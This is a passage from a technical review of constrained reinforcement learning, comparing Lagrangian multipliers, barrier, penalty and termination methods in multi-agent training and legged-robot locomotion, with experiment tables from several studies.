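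In SPOWL's ablation, by contrast, adding a decoder that reconstructs the observation did not improve safety and significantly lowered reward. The difference may come from the observations, since a model can easily ignore small hazards in an image unless it has to reconstruct them, whereas sensor readings already include the distance to hazards. SPOWL also trains its latent states to match its own predictions, which gives the model another source of information.

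The planner helps on some tasks and hurts on others. SafeDreamer's planner got more reward than its actor variant on PointButton1, where obstacles move. On PointPush1, only the actor variant found the best technique, wedging the robot's head into a gap in the box. A search over a few hundred short action sequences probably rarely finds such a precise maneuver. In SPOWL, planning alone worked well on PointGoal1, and the policy alone learned faster on DoggoGoal1. The full algorithm took over 60% of its actions from the planner and generally did better than either part alone.

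SPOWL's tests of fixed planning thresholds show why a planner needs a good cost estimate. When the estimate included the cost critic, a low threshold stopped the agent from exploring, because an untrained policy looks unsafe everywhere, while higher thresholds made violations rise quickly. When the estimate covered only the three imagined steps, the agent learned faster but needed an extremely small threshold to stay safe, which reduced its reward. A threshold of 1 allows one unsafe step in every three, or about 70 in a 200-step episode.

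Training SPOWL's five cost critics toward the lowest of their estimates led to dangerous violations. Model-free algorithms have the same problem of underestimating cost. Training the critics toward the highest estimate made the agent too cautious, and training them toward the average worked best.

There is little evidence that the multiplier itself helps. SafeDreamer's planner reached low cost without one, and on PointGoal2 adding the multiplier and the cost critic mainly made the agent more conservative. LAMBDA's ablations remove the constraint, replace the actor with a planner, or drop the optimistic and pessimistic estimates. Comparing SPOWL with TD-MPC2 shows only the combined effect of SPOWL's safety components. None of these experiments replaces the adaptive multiplier with a well-chosen fixed weight in the same world model, so they can't show how much adjusting λ during training contributes.

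## Lagrangian policy optimization with several agents

When several agents share an environment, each agent's cost depends partly on what the others do. Gu, Kuba and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation*, model this as a constrained Markov game, which is a CMDP with several agents. All the agents receive the same reward, so they cooperate, but each agent i has its own cost and its own limit d_i:

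maximize J_R(π) over all joint policies π, subject to J_C^i(π) ≤ d_i for every agent i

Each agent chooses its action from its own observation. Its cost at each step depends only on the state and that action, but the other agents also influence the next state and therefore the agent's later costs. For example, a car that runs a red light may not endanger anyone immediately, but the traffic it causes can create hazards later.

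### Why simultaneous updates can break a limit

Suppose two robots use the same narrow doorway, and each incurs a cost of 1 for every step they are both in it. If each spends 14% of a 1,000-step episode there, independently of the other, the expected cost is 1,000 × 0.14 × 0.14 = 19.6, below the limit of 25. Each robot calculates that it could raise its share to 17% for a cost of 23.8, assuming the other stays at 14%. If both do so in the same update, the cost is 28.9. In the next round both robots detect a violation and back off, although only one needs to.

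Gu and colleagues try to control this with a bound on how much one agent's cost can change:

J_C^i(new) ≤ J_C^i(old) + L_i + ν_i × (D_1 + … + D_n)

L_i is the estimated effect of agent i's own update, and D_h measures how far agent h's policy moves. The factor ν_i is 4γ/(1 − γ)² times agent i's largest cost advantage. If every agent's policy moves only a little, each agent can therefore control its own cost without accounting for the others.

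Like CPO's bound, this one is too loose to be useful at typical settings. With γ = 0.99 and a largest cost advantage of 1, ν_i is 39,600, so three agents that each change their policies by 0.01 add 1,188 to the bound, although the discounted cost cannot exceed 100.

The bound also seems to omit the direct effect of other agents' actions on an agent's cost. Suppose agent 1 incurs a cost whenever agent 2 has left a gate open, whatever agent 1 does. Agent 1's cost advantages are then all zero, so L_1 and ν_1 are zero, and the bound implies that agent 1's cost cannot rise. But it rises if agent 2 leaves the gate open more often. Gu and colleagues' theorem that every update improves reward and keeps every agent within its limit depends on this bound, so their experiments are better evidence for the method.

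### MAPPO-Lagrangian step by step

MAPPO is a version of PPO in which several agents train with a joint critic. MAPPO-Lagrangian adds a cost critic and a multiplier for each agent:

1. The agents act with their current policies, and the program records the results.
2. One reward critic, which uses the state of the whole system, estimates the team's future reward. From this the program computes a joint advantage M for every step.
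3. Each agent's cost critic gives that agent's cost advantage, A_C^i.
4. The program puts the agents in a random order.
5. The first agent trains for five passes on M − λ_i A_C^i, with PPO's clipping, and updates its multiplier λ_i after each pass.
6. The program multiplies M at every step by the new probability of the first agent's action divided by the old one. The second agent trains on the result, and so on through the order.
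7. The critics train on the recorded rewards and costs.

If M is 2 at some step and the first agent's update raises the probability of its action there from 0.5 to 0.6, the second agent trains with M = 2.4. If the update instead lowers the probability to 0.3, M becomes 1.2, because that combination of actions is now less likely.

This correction applies only to reward. The program computes the cost advantages before any agent updates and doesn't adjust them afterwards, so the expected cost for the second robot at the doorway would still be 23.8. *SafeDiSTL* (Zheng, Singh and Mangharam, 2026) explains that a later method, IsCPO, passes information from each agent's update to the next, so later agents can account for how earlier updates affect a shared constraint.

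The multiplier update also differs from PPO-Lagrangian's. It uses the cost critic's average estimate over the recorded states instead of measured episode costs, so a critic that underestimates cost also lowers λ_i.

### Does the multiplier restart at zero?

In Gu and colleagues' pseudocode, the Lagrange multiplier λ_i goes back to zero every time an agent updates its policy, and the agent has five passes to raise it again. The penalty therefore can't build up over many updates the way it does in PPO-Lagrangian. At the listed learning rate of 0.001, a violation of 10 adds 0.0001 to λ_i per pass, apart from a second term for the effect of the agent's own update. The pseudocode also computes the penalized advantage once, before λ_i has moved from zero, so a program that followed it literally would never apply a penalty.

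Restarting makes sense only if the five passes nearly solve each agent's constrained problem. Gu and colleagues acknowledge that five can be too few early in training and suggest taking more.

Their code probably works differently. Their list of settings includes a "Lagrangian coef" of 0.78, which looks like a starting value. Zhang, So and colleagues (2025), in *Solving Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control with Distributed Epigraph Form MARL*, report that the official code sets the multiplier's learning rate to 0.0000001, so the starting value largely determines λ throughout training. At that rate, a constant violation of 100 would take about 10 million updates to raise λ by 1. The official MAPPO-Lagrangian is then close to MAPPO with a fixed penalty weight, which the Lagrangian method is supposed to replace.

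SafePO's version starts λ at 0.00001 and uses a learning rate of 0.78. The other list gives 0.78 as a coefficient, so someone may have confused the two settings. Either way, the two implementations should behave very differently, and results from one are weak evidence about the other.

### MACPO, the trust-region version

Multi-Agent Constrained Policy Optimisation (MACPO) also updates the agents one after another in random order, but each agent takes a CPO step, with M as the reward advantage and d_i as the cost limit. MACPO therefore calculates the weight on cost from scratch for each update.

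In the theoretical version of MACPO, each agent can change its policy only as far as the other agents' remaining allowances permit, which would address the doorway problem if the bound were correct. The practical version uses a fixed maximum distance instead. MACPO also needs second-order calculations, which MAPPO-Lagrangian avoids.

### The original experiments

Gu and colleagues built two sets of tasks, Safe Multi-Agent MuJoCo and Safe Multi-Agent Robosuite, in which several agents control different joints of the same robot or pair of robot arms. In 2x3 HalfCheetah, for example, two agents control three joints each. The cheetah incurs a cost when it comes within 9 meters of a moving obstacle, and the four-legged Ant does when it comes within 1.8 meters of a wall or falls over.

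Over five training runs per task, MACPO and MAPPO-Lagrangian quickly brought cost down to around zero, while three unconstrained algorithms heavily violated the limits. MACPO's cost fell more steadily, but MAPPO-Lagrangian generally earned more reward and beat unconstrained MAPPO on the Ant tasks. Neither earned more reward than HAPPO, an unconstrained method with sequential updates, on any task. MACPO's cost limits were very tight, at 0.2 for Ant and 5 for HalfCheetah, so its near-zero costs don't show that it was too cautious.

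These tasks barely test separate limits, because the cost depends on the position of the robot's torso and all the agents that control one robot incur it together. The doorway problem, where independent robots get in each other's way, does not arise in the same form.

### Safety-Gymnasium's velocity tasks

Ji and colleagues ran SafePO's versions of both algorithms on eight velocity tasks with a cost limit of 25. Their normalized summary omits only Swimmer, the one task on which MAPPO-Lagrangian exceeded the limit. The table gives reward, with cost in brackets.

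| Task | MAPPO, no constraint | MAPPO-Lagrangian | MACPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x4 Ant | 4,260 (894) | 2,423 (0.00) | 2,169 (3.39) |
| 4x2 Ant | 4,309 (950) | 2,171 (0.00) | 2,172 (0.17) |
| 2x3 HalfCheetah | 5,058 (976) | 1,751 (0.33) | 2,470 (32.06) |
| 6x1 HalfCheetah | 5,062 (981) | 1,439 (0.61) | 1,831 (9.33) |
| 3x1 Hopper | 2,115 (565) | 1,002 (0.00) | 461 (25.78) |
| 9\|8 Humanoid | 975 (159) | 527 (21.00) | 512 (32.50) |
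| 2x3 Walker2d | 2,691 (575) | 1,619 (0.33) | 714 (30.22) |
| 2x1 Swimmer | 39.88 (102) | 27.89 (59.73) | −4.02 (20.83) |

MACPO exceeded the limit on four of the eight tasks, though never by more than 8. Single-agent CPO met the limit on every velocity task in the same suite, so dividing a robot among several agents may have made the trust-region method less reliable. On Swimmer, MACPO met the limit only with a policy that had a negative return.

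MAPPO-Lagrangian's cost was below 1 on six tasks, against a limit of 25. On a velocity task, a cost this low is not necessarily overcautious, because using the whole allowance would let a robot exceed the speed limit for only 25 steps in 1,000.

The rewards are better evidence of overcaution. On 6x1 HalfCheetah, MACPO earned 27% more reward than MAPPO-Lagrangian while staying well within the limit, so a better policy was possible without breaking it. The 2x3 version is a weaker example because MACPO broke the limit there. When a single policy controlled the whole HalfCheetah, PPO-Lagrangian earned a reward of 3,025 at zero cost, although the speed limits may differ.

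MAPPO-Lagrangian also lost reward when more agents shared the same robot. Its reward fell by 18% from two agents to six on HalfCheetah and by 10% from two to four on Ant, while MAPPO's hardly changed. Coordination under a constraint may become harder with more agents, but results from two robots are limited evidence. SafePO's high multiplier learning rate could also explain the drop, since early policies exceed the limit by hundreds and λ may rise far more than the task requires.

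### One limit for the whole team

Separate limits work only if each cost can be traced to the agent that caused it. Zheng and colleagues give the example of three robots carrying a large payload past an obstacle. If the payload hits the obstacle, the team shares one cost and one multiplier. Penalizing all three robots equally can cause a deadlock, because one should push sideways while the other two keep moving forward.

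SafeDiSTL divides the cost between the agents before the actor update. The cost of an episode is its worst violation, so a step adds cost only if its violation exceeds the previous worst, and it adds only the difference. If the payload overlaps the obstacle by 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.4 on successive steps, the costs are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.1, which add up to 0.4.

The program then uses a differentiable model of the robots' motion to calculate how strongly each agent's action at that step affects the worst violation. If the cost is 0.2 and the three agents' sensitivities are 6, 3 and 1, they receive costs of 0.36, 0.18 and 0.06, which average 0.2. Each agent trains on its own share, but the multiplier λ follows the team's measured cost, so a mistake in dividing the cost can't directly distort λ.

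Zheng and colleagues report 1.6 to 5.1 times as many safe successes as constrained baselines in payload transport, an 11.1% improvement in navigation, and 50% to 68% more throughput in traffic control. The method needs a differentiable model, which may be hard to obtain for robots in contact with objects. The sensitivity measures only the size of an agent's influence, not its direction, so a robot that pushes the payload away from the obstacle can receive as much of the cost as one that pushes the payload toward it.

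### Training without a central controller

A team can also share a limit without sharing a multiplier. In *Scalable Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via State Augmentation and Consensus* (2026), each of N agents takes an equal part of the team's limit d and keeps its own multiplier, which it repeatedly moves toward its neighbors' average:

λ_i ← λ_i + α(J_C^i − d/N) − ε(λ_i − average of the neighbors' λ)

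Suppose three agents share a limit of 30 and have costs of 20, 5 and 5. The team meets its limit, but the first agent's cost is 10 above its equal share. Without the last term, its multiplier would keep rising and the others' would fall. With α = 0.001, ε = 0.1 and constant costs, the first multiplier stops rising once it is 0.1 above the other two. The agents can therefore use the limit unequally, as they could with a single team multiplier.

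This works when the team's cost is a sum of the agents' costs. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* points out that many safety constraints, such as avoiding collisions, depend on the agents' joint configuration and do not split this way.

Dai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Distributed Primal-Dual Algorithm for Constrained Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning under Coupled Policies*, keep a separate limit for each agent. They object to sharing all the multipliers across the team because the multipliers can reveal private information about individual agents. In their algorithm, each agent's policy depends on the states and policy parameters of agents within a set number of network links, and agents exchange parameters only with immediate neighbors. Scalable MAPPO-Lagrangian, which the survey describes as promising in large environments, also ignores agents beyond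 a set distance.

Local information matters because the number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. A team of 20 agents with two actions each has more than a million joint actions. *Safe Multiagent Coordination via Entropic Exploration* (2024) makes a similar argument for individual constraints, because their cost estimators need the same amount of local information regardless of team size. A team constraint needs joint information, which usually gives better estimates but scales badly. The paper's algorithm adds a reward for reaching varied observations to MAPPO-Lagrangian to encourage constrained agents to explore.

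### MAPPO-Lagrangian when no violation is acceptable

Zhang, So and colleagues tested MAPPO-Lagrangian on tasks where the agents must never collide. The cost limit is therefore zero, so λ can only rise, as with SB-TRPO's baselines. They kept the official setup, in which λ stays almost constant, and tried starting values of 1 and 5. At 1, the agents generally did the tasks well but often violated the constraint. At 5, they were safer but did the tasks poorly, and when three agents had to pass through a corridor to reach three goals, they ignored the goals.

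Raising the learning rate to 0.003 did not improve the results. This was the smallest rate at which the constraint had an effect, but training was unstable, and this version performed worst of all on the three-agent particle tasks. These results fit the earlier evidence that one penalty weight rarely suits every task.

Their alternative, Def-MARL, has no multiplier. It trains policies for many possible upper bounds on the task's cost, such as the distance left to the goals, and at run time each agent looks for the lowest bound that it estimates is safe. With the same settings on all eight tasks, it was almost always safe. A policy trained with eight agents kept 99.5% of agents safe in a team of 512 at the same density. Training reached only 16 agents before the GPU ran out of memory, because the critic used the state of the whole team.

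## Legged locomotion and other real robots

A real robot's motors can deliver only so much torque and turn only so fast, and the robot can break if its body hits the ground. Roboticists who train walking controllers increasingly state these hardware limits as constraints, often mainly to save engineering work rather than to make training safe.

### Limits instead of penalty weights

The usual approach puts each limit into the reward as a penalty. In *Not Only Rewards But Also Constraints*, Kim, Oh and colleagues (2023) list earlier walking controllers with 6 to 14 reward terms and say that choosing and weighting these terms often takes several months.

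The weights are hard to choose partly because the terms have different units. *Evaluation of Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Schroth and colleagues, 2023) lists the penalties of an ordinary PPO controller, which include 0.01 times the square of any excess torque, 10 times the square of any excess joint angle, and 1 for each contact between the body and the ground. Exceeding the torque limit by 10 newton-meters therefore adds the same penalty as one body contact, and exceeding an angle limit by 0.1 radians adds a tenth as much. An engineer can't easily tell from the weights whether these trade-offs are sensible.

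A constraint is set directly on the physical quantity, and torque and speed limits are often already in the robot's description file. Constraints also carry over better to other robots. Kim and colleagues point out that a constraint requiring a trotting gait applies to any four-legged robot, whatever its size or weight.

### Simulated robots and real ones

Most walking controllers learn in simulation, where one graphics processor can run thousands of robots at once. *CaT* (Chane-Sane, Leziart and colleagues, 2024) trained on 4,096 simulated robots for 2,000 rounds, with 24 steps per robot in each round. This took one hour and produced about 197 million steps, equivalent to 45 days of walking at 50 steps per second.

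Constraint violations in simulation do no damage, so only the final policy matters. On-policy algorithms such as PPO work well because simulated data is easy to generate. Because the simulation never matches the real robot exactly, engineers randomly vary properties such as friction and motor delay during training so that the policy learns to cope with the differences.

A robot that learns on its own hardware avoids this mismatch but collects data far more slowly, which favors off-policy algorithms. Its mistakes can also damage it, so the weakness of Lagrangian methods, that λ grows only after violations, matters much more.

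### Multipliers on a robot arm

In *Value constrained model-free continuous control*, Bohez, Abdolmaleki and colleagues reverse the usual roles of reward and cost. Their agent minimizes a cost, such as power use, while keeping the reward above a minimum. The multiplier λ therefore weights the reward and rises when the reward falls below that minimum. The base algorithm is MPO, an off-policy actor-critic method that samples several actions in each state and trains the policy to imitate those with the best estimated values.

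They also make λ a function of the state, computed by the critic network. A single λ enforces the constraint only on average, so a robot could meet a speed target by alternating between moving too slowly and too fast.

Bohez and colleagues tested a Lagrangian method on a simulation of Minitaur, a small four-legged robot. With a single multiplier λ, the robot's speed swung widely before settling. With a state-dependent λ, it followed the target speed more closely. At a target of 0.5 meters per second, the constrained robot exceeded the target by 0.05 meters per second and used 143 watts. Of four fixed penalty weights, the one that came closest to these results in both speed and power exceeded the target by 0.13 meters per second and used 251 watts. The largest weight made the robot stand still.

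Bohez and colleagues trained a real Sawyer robot, an arm with seven joints, to move a cube to random positions behind obstacles while keeping it visible to a camera at least 95% of the time. Training first put all the weight on visibility. Once the arm met that limit, the weight shifted until about 80% was on reaching the target and 20% on visibility. The experiment shows that a learned multiplier works on hardware, but losing sight of a cube is not dangerous. The paper doesn't report the hours of training.

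### A robot that learns to walk by itself

Ha, Xu and colleagues (2020) trained a real Minitaur from scratch in *Learning to Walk in the Real World with Minimal Human Effort*. Yang and colleagues trace SAC-Lagrangian to this paper. The constraint limits the robot's torso tilt to 15 degrees forward or backward and 30 degrees sideways, because repeated falls can damage the motors. Recovering from each fall also takes more than 12 seconds, longer than a training episode.

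The critic learns to predict the future safety margin, the number of degrees left before the torso reaches a limit. The actor uses this estimate, but the λ update uses the margins recorded in the replay buffer. This protects λ from critic errors, though the buffer also contains data from older policies.

A single λ again controls only an average. Suppose the robot stays 10 degrees inside the limit on 95% of steps and lies on its side, 60 degrees past the limit, on the other 5%. The average margin is still +6.5 degrees, so λ falls.

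Ha and colleagues trained separate policies for walking in different directions. A scheduler chose whichever direction pointed back toward the center, to keep the robot inside its training area. The table gives the results for learning to walk forward and backward.

| Surface | Steps | Hours | Manual resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat ground | About 120,000 | 1.5 | None in two runs, two in the third |
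| Soft mattress | 200,000 | 5.5 | 20 to 30 |
| Doormat with crevices | 150,000 | 4.5 | 20 to 30 |

An earlier system needed two hours and hundreds of interventions to learn one policy on flat ground. Ha and colleagues attribute their faster learning to updating the networks at every step. Others have since reduced the time to learn walking further, to 20 minutes according to the title of *A Walk in the Park* (2022).

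The scheduler probably accounts for much of the drop in manual resets. In simulation, it cut the number of times the robot left the area to 5–10% of the baseline. The constraint's own effect is clearest in another simulated test, where the robot fell about 40 times with the multiplier and over 100 times with unconstrained SAC. A fixed penalty with the best weight led to fewer falls than the multiplier, but finding that weight took several training runs, a search Ha and colleagues consider infeasible on a real robot.

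Besides the multiplier, the robot was protected by a filter that smoothed the motor commands and a hand-designed controller that stood it up after each fall.

### Five constrained algorithms on one speed limit

Lee and colleagues, from Marco Hutter's robotics group at ETH Zürich, compared five constrained algorithms for training in simulation. The task was for ANYmal C, a four-legged robot, to walk on flat ground while keeping every joint's speed below 6 radians per second. They considered only first-order algorithms, which excluded CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian.

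They tested PPO-Lagrangian, P3O, FOCOPS, CRPO and IPO (interior-point policy optimization), which adds a penalty that grows without bound as the cost approaches its limit. They also standardized the reward and cost advantages in P3O and IPO, producing N-P3O and N-IPO.

The table gives the best run of each algorithm and the number of settings tried.

| Algorithm | Reward | Violations per episode | Settings tried |
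|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no constraint | 24.96 | 533.44 | – |
| N-P3O | 24.13 | 0.49 | 1 |
| P3O | 24.13 | 0.96 | 5 |
| CRPO | 22.28 | 0.96 | 5 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 23.68 | 0.99 | 5 |
| N-IPO | 24.67 | 1.33 | 5 |
| FOCOPS | 22.65 | 15.82 | 5 |

PPO-Lagrangian came fourth of the six constrained versions on both reward and violations, but Lee and colleagues credit only it and two others with high reward and less than one violation per episode. The differences among the better algorithms are small compared with their spreads, which are around 1 violation.

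The stronger argument against PPO-Lagrangian is how hard it was to tune. Lee and colleagues set λ = log(1 + eˣ), and their starting values of x correspond to the following starting values of λ.

| Starting λ | Learning rate of λ | Reward | Violations per episode |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.69 | 0.001 | 1.69 | 0.02 |
| 0.47 | 0 | 1.81 | 0.06 |
| 0.20 | 0 | 25.05 | 4.42 |
| 0.22 | 0.001 | 23.70 | 1.08 |
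| 0.24 | 0.001 | 23.68 | 0.99 |

Two runs set the penalty's learning rate to zero, which kept the penalty fixed at its starting value. At 0.47 the robot hardly learned to walk, and at 0.20 it walked well but broke the limit more than four times per episode.

The best runs started with a low λ and let it rise. Lee and colleagues set the cost limit to zero, so λ could only go up, as in Wagner and colleagues' experiments. If their optimizer raised x by about 0.001 per round, λ would have passed 0.47 only after about 800 rounds, when the robot could already walk. A slowly rising λ then acts as a training schedule that penalizes the robot weakly while it learns to walk and more strongly later. A limit above zero would have been a fairer test.

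P3O's penalty works differently. It is a weight κ times the estimated violation after the update, or zero if the estimate shows no violation:

κ × max(0, estimated violation)

The penalty therefore stops affecting the actor once an update has removed the estimated violation. In PPO-Lagrangian, the cost term keeps its full weight throughout the update. This difference probably explains why N-P3O worked at κ = 1 on the first attempt while PPO-Lagrangian failed at λ = 0.69.

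Standardizing also helped, since P3O needed κ = 120 without it. The cost signal does not fade when violations become rare, which Lee and colleagues see as an advantage. However, this can also make PPO-Lagrangian too cautious, as described earlier.

They also found that the cost critic tended to output negative values when violations were rare, although a cost can never be negative. Forcing its output to be positive cut violations from 0.28 to 0.05 per episode in a test with a torque limit.

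### What transferred to the robot

Lee and colleagues chose N-P3O for the hardware because it needed the least tuning and had the fewest violations. They trained a version of the robot with wheels on its legs to cross rough terrain under six kinds of constraint: joint speed, joint torque, joint position, body contact, and two measures of how smoothly the motor commands change. They raised κ from 0.1 to 0.2 on a schedule, because enforcing the constraints strongly from the start made training settle too early on a poor policy.

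The N-P3O policy was compared with a PPO policy trained on penalties for the same limits. When the robot crossed a block 20 centimeters high, N-P3O slowed before stepping down, while PPO sped up. N-P3O exceeded the joint speed limit in two short peaks and kept torque within its limit. PPO broke the limits far more often. When the robot walked sideways at full speed, N-P3O took longer strides and followed the commanded speed slightly better, with an average error of 0.276 meters per second against 0.296 for PPO.

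The short violations were harmless because Lee and colleagues trained with limits of 6 radians per second and 75 newton-meters, while the motors can handle about 8 and 100. This margin is a simple safeguard when a constraint limits only expected cost.

The published version, *Exploring Constrained Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Quadrupedal Locomotion* (2024), extends the comparison to three robot models. In the 2023 study, PPO-Lagrangian ran only in simulation.

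### Eleven constraints and a barrier

Kim and colleagues replaced most of the reward with 11 constraints. They kept three reward terms, for following the commanded speed, using little torque and moving smoothly. Some of the constraints protect the hardware, such as limits on joint speed and torque, and others define the walking style, such as step timing and foot height.

They enforce the constraints with a modified IPO, which uses a logarithmic barrier:

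J_R(π) + sum over all constraints k of log(d_k − J_C,k(π)) / t

The setting t controls how steep the barrier is. Differentiating the barrier shows that each cost gets a weight of 1 / (t × (d_k − J_C,k)), so the barrier acts like a multiplier calculated from the remaining allowance. With t = 100 and a discounted limit of 2.5, the weight is 0.01 at a cost of 1.5, 0.1 at 2.4 and 0.2 at 2.45. The weight depends only on the current cost, so it avoids the lag of an ordinary λ.

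A logarithm is undefined for negative numbers, so the barrier fails if the policy breaks a limit, as untrained policies usually do. Kim and colleagues therefore loosen each limit temporarily:

d_k at this update = max(d_k, J_C,k + α d_k)

With α = 0.02 and a cost of 10, the temporary limit is 10.05. The policy has to reduce its cost a little, and the limit falls as the cost falls.

This rule also limits the barrier's strength. The remaining allowance is at least α d_k at the start of every update, so in the example the weight starts no higher than 0.2 however long the violation has lasted, whereas an adaptive λ would keep rising. Kim and colleagues' tests fit this calculation. When they made either t or α ten times larger, which makes the maximum weight ten times smaller, the robot's unwanted body motion rose to about 0.45, above the limit of 0.35.

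They chose a barrier method over a Lagrangian one because they consider Lagrangian methods sensitive to settings such as the initial multiplier and often unstable in training. The barrier also scales easily to many constraints, because one pair of settings, t and α, covers all of them and a constraint that the policy meets by a wide margin has almost no effect. A single network with 11 outputs estimates all the costs.

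Kim and colleagues used the same method to train six four-legged robots and the humanoid Atlas, with masses from 11 to 135 kilograms. Between robots, they changed only one reward weight and some limits that depend on body size. They then ran the controllers on two real robots, Raibo and Mini-cheetah. They measured costs over about 25 minutes of Raibo walking outdoors, with a limit of 0.025 on each cost.

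| Constraint | Cost in simulation | Cost on the real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Joint angle | 0.015 | 0.007 |
| Joint speed | 0.004 | 0.001 |
| Joint torque | 0.001 | 0.002 |

This is the best hardware evidence in these studies that a constraint learned in simulation still holds outdoors, but it is somewhat indirect. The constraints applied to a teacher policy with access to information such as ground friction, and the policy on the robot only learned to imitate the teacher. The limits are also looser than they look. Each joint counts as one twelfth of the cost, so a single joint could be out of range 30% of the time without the cost exceeding 0.025.

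P3O also met the constraints in Kim and colleagues' simulations but ended very close to several of the limits. Its penalty disappears once the policy is feasible, whereas the barrier keeps pushing the policy away from the limits. That margin is useful on hardware, but it leaves more of the constraint allowance unused than P3O does.

### Constraints as terminations

*CaT*, short for "constraints as terminations", has no multiplier, barrier or cost critic. A violation reduces the reward the robot can still earn, as if the episode might have ended at that point. The probability of ending is:

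δ = largest over all constraints of p × (violation / recent maximum violation)

The setting p is the highest probability allowed for that constraint. The program multiplies the current reward and all later rewards by 1 − δ, but the simulated robot keeps walking, so it can learn to recover.

If p is 0.25 and a joint exceeds its torque limit by half the largest recent excess, δ is 0.125 and an expected future reward of 100 falls by 12.5. After ten such steps in a row, later rewards count for 26% of their original value.

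Each violation removes a fraction of future reward, so multiplying all rewards by ten does not change the balance between reward and constraints, whereas it would with an ordinary λ. However, a policy with little future reward is penalized little, and the method requires rewards that are never negative. Only the worst violation counts at each step, so a robot that is already breaking one limit badly gets no extra penalty for breaking another slightly.

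Chane-Sane and colleagues chose this design for its simplicity. It requires changing only a few lines of a PPO program, and it handled more than 60 constraint terms without grouping them. They set p to 1 for constraints on collisions and foot impact, and raised it from 0.05 to 0.25 during training for the others. When p was 1 for every constraint, the robot learned nothing, because an untrained robot always breaks some limit.

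On flat ground in simulation, CaT earned a reward of 683 and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time, while N-P3O earned 593 and exceeded it 8% of the time. Chane-Sane and colleagues reproduced the N-P3O baseline themselves, using costs that grow with the size of the violation. Lee and colleagues had found that simple yes-or-no costs led to fewer violations, so this choice may have weakened the baseline.

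The real robot was Solo-12, a light four-legged robot that should not exceed 3 newton-meters of torque at any joint. It made 40 attempts at each of three obstacles: stairs, a slope and a platform about as high as its body. Motion-capture cameras tracked its position to give the robot the shape of the ground ahead. It succeeded in 79.4% of attempts and exceeded the torque limit 0.5% of the time.

A second version also turned the walking task into a constraint by requiring the robot to stay close to the commanded speed. It succeeded in 90.6% of attempts but exceeded the torque limit 1.7% of the time. The largest gain was on stairs climbed sideways, which the first version often did not attempt.

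### Tasks made of constraints, and limits on energy

Lagrange multipliers are most useful when constraints define the whole task. In 2025, roboticists taught Tachyon 3, a robot with six wheels and telescopic legs, to stand up using only constraints, with no ordinary reward. They used QRSAC-Lagrangian, which adds multipliers to a version of SAC that learns the distribution of returns. The multipliers weight the parts of the task against each other, and training sets them automatically. The roboticists report fast, stable learning and tested the result both in simulation and on the real robot.

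This approach shifts the design work to choosing the limits. Once the robot meets every constraint, it gets no reward for doing better, so the limits have to describe good rather than merely acceptable performance.

*ECO* (2026) applies a newer kind of constraint, a limit on energy use, to a walking humanoid. The engineer has to know a reasonable energy budget in advance, and a robot can meet a tight budget by walking slowly. Bohez and colleagues avoided both problems by fixing a minimum speed and minimizing power.

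*Passive-Dynamic-Walking-Inspired Dynamics Guidance for Energy-Efficient Humanoid Locomotion* (2026) objects more generally that effort penalties and energy constraints both act on the training objective, where energy competes with speed and stability, without specifying how the robot should organize an efficient step.

### Which methods reach the hardware

The table covers the studies in which a trained policy ran on a real robot.

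| Study | What enforces the limits | Base algorithm | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bohez and colleagues | Lagrange multiplier for each state | MPO, off-policy | Sawyer arm |
| Ha and colleagues | Lagrange multiplier | SAC, off-policy | Minitaur |
| Lee and colleagues | Penalty that switches off | PPO, on-policy | Wheeled-legged ANYmal |
| Kim and colleagues | Logarithmic barrier | TRPO, on-policy | Raibo and Mini-cheetah |
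| Chane-Sane and colleagues | Termination | PPO, on-policy | Solo-12 |
| Tachyon 3 | Lagrange multiplier | QRSAC, off-policy | Tachyon 3 |

Three of these six studies deployed a Lagrangian method, and all three methods are off-policy. The other three trained walking with on-policy algorithms in large-scale simulation and used non-Lagrangian methods. Six studies are too few to estimate how common each method is in robotics.

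There is less evidence against multipliers than the frequent criticism of them suggests. Kim and colleagues and Chane-Sane and colleagues both cite the 2017 CPO paper for the instability of Lagrangian methods, but these methods were more reliable than CPO in the later Safety Gym comparison. Chane-Sane and colleagues did not include a Lagrangian baseline. The one that Lee and colleagues included performed about as well as most of the other methods after more tuning, even with a limit of zero, which suits it badly.

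The multiplier is less convenient with many constraints because each needs its own λ, and a poor starting value for any of them can stop the robot from learning to walk. Lee and colleagues searched over starting values for one constraint, but this would be impractical for 11 or 60. The barrier and termination methods replace the search with one or two settings shared across constraints.

However, a shared setting cannot adjust when one constraint needs much more weight than the others. An adaptive λ can, as can a P3O coefficient that grows with violations, although Lee and colleagues kept theirs, κ, on a fixed schedule. None of these comparisons included a fair test, which would give PPO-Lagrangian the same dozen constraints, limits slightly above zero, and low starting multipliers.
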